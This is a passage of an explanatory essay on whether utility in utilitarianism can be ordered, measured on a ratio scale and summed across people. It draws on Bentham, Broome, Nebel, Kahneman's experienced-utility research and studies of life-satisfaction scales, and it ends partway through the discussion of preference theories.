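# Utility in utilitarianism and whether it is an ordered, calculable quantity

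## What it takes for utility to be a quantity

Utilitarianism is a family of ethical theories on which the right thing to do is whatever produces the most good. Jeremy Bentham set the view out clearly in the eighteenth century, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the nineteenth, and economists have contributed to it throughout. Utilitarians traditionally call the good they seek "utility", though, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* notes, they disagree about how to understand the word. Anyone who speaks of the greatest sum of utility assumes that it comes in amounts and that different people's amounts can be added together.

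Masses can be added together. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2023) gives examples of properties that don't seem to add up in this way, such as the beauty of two sculptures, or the hardness of a diamond and the hardness of some talc. Whether utility is more like mass or more like beauty depends on what utilitarians mean by "utility" and on how much arithmetic their theory requires.

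### The parts of the doctrine

In *Modern utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome splits the classical theory into four principles. Consequentialism is the claim that one should do whichever available act has the best consequences. The principle of personal good is the claim that how good an outcome is depends only on how good it is for people, though most utilitarians today would include animals as well. Additivity is the claim that this goodness is the total of individual wellbeing, meaning how good a life, or a part of a life, is for the one living it. Hedonism is the claim that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Few modern authors accept all four without reservation, and many have replaced hedonism with some other account of wellbeing, which leaves the first three principles as the core of the theory.

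The parts come apart. Rule utilitarians, for instance, keep the sum but use it to choose rules, and then judge acts by the rules. Defenders of the priority view keep consequentialism and personal good but change the arithmetic. In place of the plain total

G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …

where each g is one person's wellbeing, they first put every g through a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, and add the results. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 36 and Bob 1, and another gives them 16 each. The plain totals are 37 and 32, so the unequal outcome wins. The square roots add up to 7 and 8, so the equal one does.

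Utilitarianism needs utility to be a quantity because it adds utility up. Someone who held only that outcomes matter, and that wellbeing makes them good, could make do with a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Adding requires numbers, and the numbers have to stand for something. Non-utilitarians have this concern too. Nebel (2021) points out in *Utils and Shmutils* that wellbeing matters even if other things also matter, so anyone who weighs policies partly by their effects on people's lives has reason to care how those effects combine.

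### What Bentham defined

Despite his reputation for calculation, Bentham attached no number to utility when he defined it. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he called it "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit", and went on to list advantage, pleasure, good and happiness, along with the prevention of their opposites. On this definition, utility is a property of things like bridges and laws, not the happiness they produce in people. It is a tendency, like fragility, and one thing may have more of it than another.

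Bentham defines the interest of a community as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it", and says that a thing serves a person's interest when it tends to add to the sum total of that person's pleasures. An action conforms to the principle of utility when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than to reduce it. So the amounts are amounts of pleasure and happiness, and utility is what produces them. Later writers began to call the benefit itself "utility", which Broome thinks has done real damage. "Wellbeing" is the clearer word for the benefit.

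Bentham's account leaves open what to add up and whether it can be added. He remarked in passing that benefit, advantage, pleasure, good and happiness all come to the same thing in this context. If they do not, his definition does not settle which of them to add up. He also took for granted that they can be added. He later came to dislike the word "utility". In a note of 1822 he complained that it does not point clearly enough to pleasure and pain, and does not lead the reader to think of the number of people affected, which he regarded as the largest factor in the standard of right and wrong. He preferred to speak of the greatest happiness principle.

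### Two senses of "functional"

One proposed repair is to define utility functionally, but "functional" has two unrelated meanings, and people who ask for a functional definition do not always say which they want.

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when x ranks above y. Welfare economists use a slightly richer version. As Nebel describes it, a wellbeing measure assigns each outcome a list of numbers, one for each person's lifetime wellbeing, and a social welfare function then ranks the lists. The utilitarian social welfare function ranks them by their sums.

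A function of this kind presupposes a ranking. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome urges philosophers to begin with what is better than what, partly because some perfectly good rankings have no utility function. His example is leximin, which ranks one distribution above another if its worst-off person is better off. If the worst-off people are equally well off, the comparison moves to the second worst-off, and so on.

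Leximin ranks any two distributions, but no assignment of real numbers matches its ranking, because there are more levels of wellbeing than there are fractions. Suppose there are two people, and wellbeing varies continuously. For any level w, the distribution (w, w + 2) ranks above (w, w + 1), so their two numbers would have to differ, and some fraction would lie in the gap between them. If w rises by any amount, however small, both new distributions rank above both old ones, so the new gap lies wholly above the old gap and contains a different fraction. Each level of w would therefore need its own fraction. But the fractions can be written out in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can hold every point of a continuous line.

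Philosophers of mind mean something else by "functional". Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Pain, on this view, is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature pull away and avoid the cause next time. Utility in this sense would be whatever inner state steers an agent's choices towards the option with more of it. Economic theory has a thinner version of this idea. As Broome explains, one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it. This definition makes no claim about what goes on inside the person. It draws on both senses of "functional", since preference supplies the ranking and a mathematical function records it.

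Neither sense yields a quantity by itself. A cat might always choose the cushion over the chair and the chair over the floor. Something in the cat steers its choices, but the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe those choices exactly as well as 100, 2 and 1. Conversely, an official can score ten policies by an arbitrary rule and produce a mathematical function that has nothing to do with anyone's wellbeing or choices.

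### Complete, partial and well-ordered

A ranking must meet two conditions for a utility function to represent it, but these are not always enough: leximin meets both and still can't be represented. Nebel illustrates the conditions with rods, ranked by the relation "at least as long as". For outcomes, the relation is "at least as good as".

*Transitivity* means that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

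*Completeness*: for any a and b, either a is at least as good as b, or b is at least as good as a.

If a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as a, they are equally good. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable. A ranking that is both complete and transitive is a complete ordering. A transitive ranking that may leave some pairs incomparable is a partial ordering.

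Numbers can represent preferences only if the preferences are transitive. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. The number for tea would have to be greater than those for coffee and juice, but the number for juice would also have to be greater than the one for tea. Milder failures of transitivity occur even in physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, actual comparisons of physical magnitudes establish only approximate equality, which is not transitive. In a long row of rods, each can be indistinguishable from its neighbour while the two at the ends are plainly unequal.

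The Pareto principle gives a partial ordering. Economists state it in terms of preference: one state of affairs is better than another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Suppose Ann and Bob each prefer whatever gives them more wellbeing, and write Ann's number before Bob's. Then (6, 5) is better than (5, 5), because Ann gains and Bob loses nothing. But if Pareto is the only test, (4, 9) is incomparable with both, because Bob prefers it and Ann does not. Broome calls the principle "very weak and fairly useless" as a moral theory, because real choices so rarely satisfy its condition. Adding each pair gives totals of 11, 10 and 13, so (4, 9) ranks first. This ordering is complete only because any two real numbers are comparable, so anyone who doubts that all outcomes are comparable has a reason to doubt that such numbers for wellbeing exist.

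Writers on ethics sometimes ask for outcomes to be "well-ordered", and usually mean completely ordered. In mathematics, a well-ordering is a total order (one without ties) in which every non-empty subset has a least element. The counting numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ... are well-ordered, but the real numbers in their usual order are not, because there is no least number above zero. Half of any such number is smaller and still above zero. The axiom of choice implies that some ordering of the reals is a well-ordering, but it would have nothing to do with which number is greater. A utilitarian does not need every set of outcomes to have a worst member, and has to allow ties because two different outcomes can be equally good.

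A maximiser needs the set of available options to have a best member. A complete ordering guarantees at least one when there are finitely many options, but may not when there are infinitely many. Broome discusses, for a different purpose, a formula on which the value of a quantity t of something with quality q is qt/(t + 1). If q is 10, then t = 1 is worth 5, t = 9 is worth 9, t = 99 is worth 9.9 and t = 999 is worth 9.99. The value keeps rising with t but never reaches 10. An agent who can choose any t therefore has a complete ordering of the options but no best option, so no act satisfies the instruction to do the act with the best consequences.

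### Which scale a sum needs

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of debate, its members still disagreed. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely the numbers can be changed without losing information.

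On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so they can be replaced by any others that preserve that order. Mineral hardness is the standard example. On the usual scale, diamond's number equals topaz's plus gypsum's, but as Nebel observes, that does not make diamond's hardness the sum of the other two.

On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, ratios of differences are also meaningful. A rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. Ratios of the temperatures themselves are meaningless on these scales. Sixty is twice thirty, but 60 and 30 °C are 140 and 86 °F, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the hotter temperature is only about a tenth higher. Every number on an interval scale can be multiplied by the same positive constant and increased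 or decreased by another constant without changing what the scale represents.

On a *ratio* scale, such as length in metres, zero means none of the quantity, and the only permitted change is multiplying every value by the same positive number, as when converting inches to centimetres. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is therefore also twice as long in centimetres.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson criticise using this scheme to guide the design of statistical software. The test of harmless changes is still the right one for a utilitarian total, because a verdict about which outcome is better should not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

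Consider first a choice in which the same n people exist whatever happens. Multiply everyone's wellbeing by the same positive number a, and add to each person's figure a constant of that person's own, b₁ for the first person, b₂ for the second and so on. The total G becomes

aG + (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ).

The bracket is the same for every outcome, so the ranking does not change. Suppose outcome X gives Ann 3 and Bob 5, and outcome Y gives them 6 and 4, for totals of 8 and 10. If we double all the numbers, add 100 to Ann's and take 7 from Bob's, the totals become 109 and 113, and Y is still ahead. An interval scale is therefore enough, provided the multiplier a is the same for everybody. Rescaling one person's numbers alone can reverse the ranking. A gain of one unit to Ann must be as large as a gain of one unit to Bob, but we don't need to know which of them is better off.

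When a choice affects how many people there are, the ranking of outcomes can depend on where the zero is set. Multiplying everyone's number by a and adding b changes a total of G into aG + nb, where n is the number of people. Because n differs between outcomes, the choice of b can change which outcome ranks first. Comparing totals across populations of different sizes therefore requires a ratio scale, which has a non-arbitrary zero, and again a common unit. The philosopher Simon Knutsson concludes that comparing total amounts of happiness and suffering has the same requirement, and he doubts that either has enough structure to meet it.

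Nebel is even stricter about the fixed-population case. Two objects at 2 °C do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C; the 4 is a sum of differences from the freezing point of water. He argues that an interval scale similarly lets us add people's gains and losses between two outcomes, but not their wellbeing. This distinction does not affect choices between outcomes in which the same people exist. But it does mean that to sum wellbeing, one must show that a life at the zero level contains no wellbeing, rather than just declare that level to be zero.

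Length has a ratio scale because people can lay rods end to end. Nebel sets out five axioms which together guarantee that one can assign numbers to rods so that the number for two joined rods is the sum of their separate numbers. Two of the axioms are transitivity and completeness, so this kind of additive measurement presupposes a complete ordering. Stevens thought theorists made too much of physical addition. He counted the sone scale of loudness as a ratio scale, and it rests on listeners' judgements of how many times louder one tone is than another. If he is right, a ratio scale for a feeling is not absurd. But each listener compares only their own sensations, while utilitarians have to add utility across people.

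### The four demands

Anyone who takes the instruction to maximise total utility literally has four things to supply.

1. Definition. They must say what wellbeing consists in, exactly enough for there to be a fact about whether a life contains more of it or less.
2. Ordering. They must show that "at least as good as" is transitive and complete over the outcomes people choose between, and that the available options include a best one. A partial ordering would still rule out some acts, but it would leave others with no verdict between them.
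3. Addition across people. They must find a unit common to everyone and, where numbers of people vary, a true zero.
4. Calculation. They must show that someone could work the total out. It is computable if an algorithm that always finishes can give it to any desired precision, and tractable if the time this takes does not explode as the problem grows.

Whether utility can be calculated is somewhat separate from whether it is a quantity. The number of grains of sand on Earth at noon today is a definite quantity, though nobody will ever know it. A utilitarian could accept that a similarly unknowable total of utility makes acts right or wrong, but would then need some other way of deciding what to do.

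## Utility as pleasure

Hedonists define utility as the balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure and pain seem to come in amounts, since one toothache can be worse than another and last longer. Bentham devoted a short chapter of his *Introduction* to how a legislator might measure them.

### Bentham's calculation

Bentham holds that the value of a pleasure or pain to one person, considered by itself, depends on four circumstances, which are its intensity, duration, certainty, and propinquity (how soon it will come). Anyone judging an act must also consider the fecundity of the pleasure or pain, which is the chance that more of the same will follow, and its purity, which is the chance that the opposite will not follow. When several people are involved, a seventh circumstance is extent, the number of people the act affects.

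The procedure starts with any one person whom the act affects. One values each pleasure and pain that the act produces at first, then those that come later, which account for fecundity and purity. One then subtracts the pains from the pleasures. After doing the same for everyone else affected, one totals the gains and the losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains.

Bentham's chapter contains no numerical example. Suppose a town council must decide whether to allow an evening park concert that 200 people would attend and that would keep 50 neighbours awake.

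| | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener: the music | +3 | 2 | 0.9 | +5.4 |
| Listener: pleasant memories | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Listener: headache next day | −2 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Neighbour: the noise | −4 | 2 | 0.9 | −7.2 |
| Neighbour: tiredness next day | −1 | 8 | 0.5 | −4.0 |

The value of each pleasure or pain is its intensity times its duration in hours times its probability. Each listener has a net gain of 5.3 and each neighbour a net loss of 11.2, so the totals are 1,060 for the 200 listeners and −560 for the 50 neighbours. The balance is +500, so by this calculation the council should allow the concert.

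Anyone can count the hours and the people, and weather records might support the 0.9. The other probabilities are guesses, and so is the assumption that all the listeners have the same sort of evening. Multiplying the numbers is also an assumption, because Bentham says which circumstances raise the value of a pleasure but gives no formula for combining them. The table also has no column for propinquity, so the calculation treats tomorrow's headache as mattering as much as tonight's music.

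The intensities are a bigger problem, because nobody has defined a unit of intensity, so there is no reason to give the music a 3 rather than a 2. The sum also assumes that one unit of pain cancels one unit of pleasure. If pains weigh twice as much, each listener is 4.7 ahead and each neighbour is 22.4 behind. The balance becomes 940 − 1,120 = −180, and the council should refuse. Nobody could tell which calculation is right by observing the concert more closely.

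Bentham came close to admitting this. To show that people already reason his way, he noted that an estate in land is worth more the longer the owner will have it, the more certain it is and the sooner it comes. But the intensity of the pleasures the owner will get from the land is "never thought of", he wrote, because it depends on how the owner uses the land. His example supports including duration, certainty and nearness, which people can measure in time or state as odds, but it leaves out intensity, which has no unit. He wanted people to keep the whole process in view, but did not expect them to go through it before every moral judgement or every law.

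Francis Hutcheson used arithmetic in ethics before Bentham did. His *Inquiry* of 1725 contains formulas such as M = B × A, where M is the public good a person produces, B is the person's benevolence and A is their ability, although benevolence, like pleasure, had no unit.

### Edgeworth's instrument

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined the measuring device that Bentham lacked, "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual". It would draw that height as a curve on a moving surface, and the area between the curve and the zero line would be the quantity of happiness between two times. Bentham's intensity times duration is the special case in which the curve stays flat. For example, two hours at height 3 have an area of 6. In a longer extract in the online collection *quotes hedonimetry*, the needle flickers with the passions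 and sinks near zero for hours. Edgeworth also allows there for readings that deviate from the person's own consciousness according to some law of errors.

Edgeworth meant this as part of a science. According to Baccini's (2025) reconstruction in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, he gave each individual a mathematical function for turning stimuli into pleasure, and tied capacity for pleasure to the individual's place in the evolutionary order. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, which he took to be equal for everyone.

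The area under a graph of pleasure over time depends on the scale of the vertical axis. One hour at height 3 has an area of 3, and two hours at height 2 have an area of 4, so the longer pleasure is greater. Squaring every height keeps the heights in the same order but changes the areas to 9 and 8, so the shorter pleasure becomes greater. An instrument that recorded only which moments were more pleasant than others would not give a quantity of happiness.

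### Adding up the moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, revived Edgeworth's idea and worked out the conditions that justify using the area as a measure. They separate experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels, from decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. They give the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility for him even though their experienced utility differs.

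They start from ratings of momentary pleasure or pain, which people can give while an experience is going on. The ratings need carry only order and a neutral point. Kahneman and colleagues then impose three conditions on the total value of an extended experience:

- Adding a stretch that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
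- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They prove that these conditions hold if and only if there is a function v, which never falls as the rating rises and has v(0) = 0, such that the experience with the greater total is always the one with the greater value of

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the rating at time t. The function v turns ratings into amounts, and it is fixed except for the choice of unit. In other words, it gives a ratio scale.

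It may seem odd that a ratio scale can come out of ratings that carry only order and a zero. The extra information comes from time. Suppose that an hour of pain at level 6 is exactly as bad as three hours at level 3. Then level 6 must have three times the weight of level 3, although 6 is only twice 3. Durations can also set the exchange rate between pleasure and pain that the council had to invent. If two hours of the music exactly make up for one hour of the noise, for the same person, the noise is twice as bad as the music is good. (If the ratings already have equal steps, a further condition lets one integrate them directly, without v.)

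But someone still has to judge that one hour at level 6 is as bad as three hours at level 3. The theorem assumes a ranking of whole experiences and shows what form that ranking must have. Kahneman and colleagues suggest thinking of the ranking as a benevolent social planner's. Two planners could satisfy all the theorem's conditions and still disagree, one giving agony three times the weight of discomfort and the other thirty times.

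Philosophers are more likely to object to the third condition, which makes the value of each part independent of the rest. Mitrouchev's *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* raises problems for both this condition and indifference to timing. Kahneman and colleagues reply to the most obvious counterexample, that a strenuous walk is less welcome after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. They say that the tennis makes the walk less pleasant, so the walk's ratings already include the effect. That seems right, but it does not answer people who think a life that goes from misery to happiness is better than one that goes the other way, even if both contain the same moments and so have the same integral.

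The neutral point matters too, because adding wellbeing across populations of different sizes requires a true zero. Kahneman and colleagues compare the neutral point to the temperature that feels neither hot nor cold. They say that what produces the neutral feeling varies with circumstances, but the feeling is constant. They assume that a person uses the rating scale in the same way over time, but concede that this probably fails between infancy and adulthood. Skyrms and Narens later argued, in *Measuring the hedonimeter* (2019), that a representation theorem for pleasure is possible. Such a theorem would prove that numbers can match comparisons of pleasure that obey certain rules.

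### What patients remember

Asking people afterwards how much pain they felt is easier than recording it every minute. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) tested whether this works with 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. The colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. Their examinations lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. If patients had added up their pain, they should have remembered the longer examinations as worse. But Kahneman and colleagues report that the overall rating had a correlation of only 0.03 with duration, compared with 0.67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and in the final moments. They call this the peak-end rule.

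If it is true, a doctor could improve the memory of an examination by making it longer, provided the extra time hurts less than what came before. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried this with 682 outpatients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. Pain and remembered discomfort are both scored out of 10.

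| | Usual procedure | Prolonged procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Only the differences in final pain and remembered discomfort were statistically significant. Over about five years, 53% of the prolonged group and 48% of the others came back for another colonoscopy. That difference could easily be due to chance, though it became significant after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history and findings.

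Patients in the trial who had the prolonged procedure remembered less pain than those who had the usual one, although the two groups had about the same total pain. Average pain multiplied by duration was about 97 for the prolonged procedure and 99 for the usual one. The added time was short, and chance differences in the earlier minutes were enough to hide whatever pain it contributed, so the figures do not quite show that the prolonged group had more pain overall.

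Kahneman and colleagues also describe a cleaner experiment with cold water. Each of 32 people held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in it for the same 60 seconds and then for 30 more, while the water warmed to 15 °C, which is still painful. When asked to choose which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased at the end. This result doesn't depend on any unit of intensity, because the longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

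So neither memories nor choices are a safe guide to summed pain, which makes it hard to infer total pleasure from what people choose. This does not show that the total is meaningless, since the researchers had minute-by-minute ratings to compare with the memories. It also does not show that the total is what matters, since a defender of memory could say that people who choose the longer trial simply care about how an experience ends. But their choice looks more like a mistake than a considered view about endings, because nearly everybody avoided the extra pain when Kahneman and colleagues, in unpublished experiments, asked people to choose between such trials described side by side.

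People do remember something about the intensity of pain. In the 2003 trial, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with the average level of pain (0.56) than with the worst moment (0.44), the final minutes (0.33) or duration (0.10). *Mental effort and discomfort* reports similar results from experiments on a tiring mental task, in which the peak, the end and the average each helped to predict remembered discomfort, but the total did not. A hedonist also has to count the memories themselves. Prolonging an examination might reduce the pain in a patient's life as a whole if it leads them to dread the next one less, or to agree to one that finds a cancer.

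### Whether pleasures have anything in common

In these experiments people rated one kind of unpleasantness at a time. A hedonist's total has to combine the pleasures of a hot bath, of finishing a proof and of hearing that a friend is out of danger. If these pleasures all share a felt quality, each can have more or less of it. Kahneman and colleagues think they share one, which they describe as "salient and readily recognized", but they don't argue for this.

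Many philosophers have failed to find a feeling that all pleasures share. Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, could find nothing common to all pleasures except that the people who have them apprehend them as desirable. Derek Parfit compared satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and concluded that they shared no distinctive quality. If he was right, "the amount of pleasure" may not be well defined.

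Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness is like loudness. A trumpet and a waterfall sound nothing alike, and we can't pick out an ingredient of pure loudness in both, yet one is louder than the other. Pleasantness could likewise be a dimension along which very different experiences vary. The comparison gives some hope to anyone who wants to add pleasures, since Stevens thought listeners could put loudness on a ratio scale. It also shows that pleasures can be very varied and still have a common measure. But it doesn't establish that the dimension exists, and people who readily say which of two sounds is louder may have no idea whether they found a bath more pleasant than a mathematical proof. Mill also thought some pleasures were of higher quality than others, whatever their amounts.

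The other reply defines pleasure by an attitude instead of a common feeling. On this view, an experience is pleasant if the person having it likes it, or wants it to continue, for its own sake. The bath and the proof then don't need to have anything in common except that the same person likes both. The view also fits reports from patients who say, after taking morphine, that the pain is still there but they no longer mind it. Fred Feldman goes further and treats pleasure itself as an attitude, that of being pleased about something, which need not involve any particular sensation.

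The attitude view gives the hedonist one kind of thing to add, but still no unit. Measuring how much more someone likes the proof than the bath is as hard as measuring how much more intense the pleasure was. Durations might help here too, if the person could say how many minutes in the bath are worth one minute of the proof. One objection to the view is that most people would say they want to stay in the bath because it is pleasant, whereas on this account it is pleasant because they want to stay in. Another is that it brings hedonism very close to the theory that wellbeing is getting what one wants, except that only wants about one's own present experience count.

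### Happiness on a scale

Governments and economists mostly rely on surveys to measure how people feel. The General Social Survey in the United States asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and other surveys ask how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with life differs from pleasure, since someone in constant pain may be satisfied with a life devoted to work they value. But the British Treasury's guidance on appraising policies draws on such answers, and no other measure of how people feel has been collected as widely.

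Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that answers on such scales can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They grant that people's states of happiness are completely ordered (they loosely say "well-ordered") and that everyone uses the categories in the same way. But an ordering does not determine the distances between states.

In one of their examples, 20% of group A are not too happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are very happy. In group B the figures are 19%, 53% and 28%, so B looks happier. Following common practice, they fit a bell curve to each group, with the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1. Group A then has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.60 and 0.68 for group B. B has the higher mean, but its happiness is also more spread out, so its unhappiest members are worse off than A's.

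Now stretch the bottom of the scale by replacing every level x with −e^(−cx), where c is a positive number. Everyone stays in the same order. A group with mean m and standard deviation s now has a mean of

−e^(−cm + c²s²/2).

With c = 2 this is about −0.74 for A and −0.76 for B, so A is happier on average, even though no one has changed an answer. Bond and Lang prove that whenever the two standard deviations differ, stretching the bottom or the top of the scale by some amount will reverse the order of the means, and in large samples the estimated standard deviations almost always differ.

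In an empirical companion paper with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) retested nine well-known findings. One was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans grew much richer over several decades without reporting more happiness. Stretching the bottom of the scale with c above about 0.68 makes average happiness rise with national income, but the rise is not statistically significant at the 5% level until c reaches 2.25.

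The argument is valid, so the dispute is about which stretches are believable. With c = 2, a unit of the original scale just below the lower boundary becomes more than seven times as large as one just above it. Bond and Lang think the data give no reason to prefer one spacing to another, but their critics think people can tell us something about the spacing they use.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, whose revised version includes a survey from April 2026, tested whether 1,127 people in Britain and the United States treated the steps on a satisfaction scale as equal. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the eleven numbers had been in their minds. They scored unevenness from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when one step covers the whole range. The average among people who passed their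 checks was 0.17. About 36% said they had wanted equal steps, and very few people scored above 0.5. A different method, comparing people's ratings of their height with their actual height, gave about 0.14.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this unevenness mild, but it is not negligible. The score would also be about 0.17 if half the steps on the scale were three times as wide as the other half, and sliders left in random positions score about 0.3 on average. Some of the unevenness should cancel out in large groups, because it varies from person to person with little pattern. The method also assumes that there are distances between levels of satisfaction and that people can report them, which someone who thinks happiness has only an order will not accept. Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite some behavioural evidence from a 2022 study by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, in which people's satisfaction with their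 jobs, housing and health predicted whether they later quit them, and the relationship was nearly a straight line.

They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If the response scale can be stretched in any way, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that an apparent gain in wellbeing becomes an apparent loss. If the scale is no more uneven than people typically report, the share falls to 25%, and hardly any of the papers' main results that were originally statistically significant can change sign. The sizes of effects are less reliable. The income needed to make up for being unemployed, for example, varies substantially even under modest stretches. The sign is enough to show that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but a utilitarian needs the sizes to weigh one group's new jobs against another group's higher taxes.

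Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing medians, whose ranking stays the same however the scale is stretched. That doesn't help a utilitarian, who needs the total, which is the mean multiplied by the number of people. Two groups of equal size and equal median can have very different totals.

People may mean different things by the same answer even if each of them spaces the scale evenly. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online respondents calibration questions that should have had the same answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in how people used the scale, which correlated with demographic characteristics. This is compatible with Kaiser and Lepinteur's finding that uneven spacing is largely unrelated to such characteristics, since two people can both use equal steps while one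 person's steps are twice as large as the other's. Their answers would then lack the common unit needed to add them.

Interviews are less reassuring than the sliders. Fabian and colleagues (2024) interviewed 100 people in the United Kingdom at length about how they chose their answers. Many never used the top of the scale, and major shocks seemed to change what its points meant, so a 7 before a bereavement and a 7 after it may not represent the same level of satisfaction. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some respondents use only a few focal numbers, and that education predicts who does. He thinks this helps explain why, in earlier research, education seemed to do little or nothing for life satisfaction once income was taken into account.

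Adding up wellbeing scores also requires knowing where zero lies. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, the Happier Lives Institute reports a pilot with 128 people, which gave tentative support for roughly equal steps between points on the scale. On average, respondents put the point at which they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3 out of 10, but the point at which they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. A person whose life rates a 3 lowers the total by existing if the true zero is 5.3, but raises it if the true zero is 1.3.

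## Utility as satisfied preferences or a list of goods

Even a perfect record of someone's pleasure would cover only how their life felt to them. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked whether anything else matters to us. He imagined a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, you believe it is all really happening. Everybody else can use a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

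Nozick thought that we would not plug into the experience machine for life, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make. A hedonist cannot count any of these as losses in themselves. The machine can produce any pattern of pleasure over time, so for a hedonist a life inside it could be better than any life outside.

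Some people might refuse for poor reasons, such as distrust of the machine or fear of such a big change. Nozick's 1989 example involves no machine. Someone takes pride in their art, their marriage and their children, and never finds out that the critics only pretend to admire the art, the spouse has secret affairs and the children detest their parent. Few of us would want such a life for our own children, however pleasant it felt.

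Hedonists can reply that this shows what we want, not what is good for us. Many utilitarians have concluded instead that what is good for people depends on what they want. Nozick, however, wrote that a connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) likens his original passage to a Rorschach inkblot, because different readers find different arguments in it.

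Economists had already moved away from pleasure for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should use only the order of people's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, adds that people's choices, which others can observe, reveal their preferences, at least when they choose what they really prefer.

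### What the preference view claims

On the preference view, a person's life goes better for them to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. A preference is satisfied when things are as the person wants them to be, whether or not the person feels satisfied. The word is used much as it is in mathematics, where the number 3 satisfies the equation x + 2 = 5.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes an exile who strongly wanted to be a successful parent but can get no news of home. The education the exile chose leaves one child unemployable, and another becomes a petty thief. On the preference view, these outcomes make the exile's life worse, even if the exile dies content. Parfit argues that it would make no difference if the children's lives went wrong only after the exile's death, since death just ensures that the exile never finds out. People in Nozick's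 machine also feel satisfied while many of their preferences about the world go unmet.

In a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), Broome states the view in terms of histories, meaning complete courses of events. Whichever of two histories a person prefers is better for them, and if they prefer neither, neither is better. A hedonist could agree, if people always preferred the history that gave them more pleasure. The preference theorist must add that the history is better *because* the person prefers it. "Prefer" therefore cannot mean "think better", or the definition would be circular. Broome thinks it better to get up early on Saturdays, but sometimes he stays in bed. The preference theorist has to go by his disposition to choose, not his judgement about which is better.

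### Which preferences count

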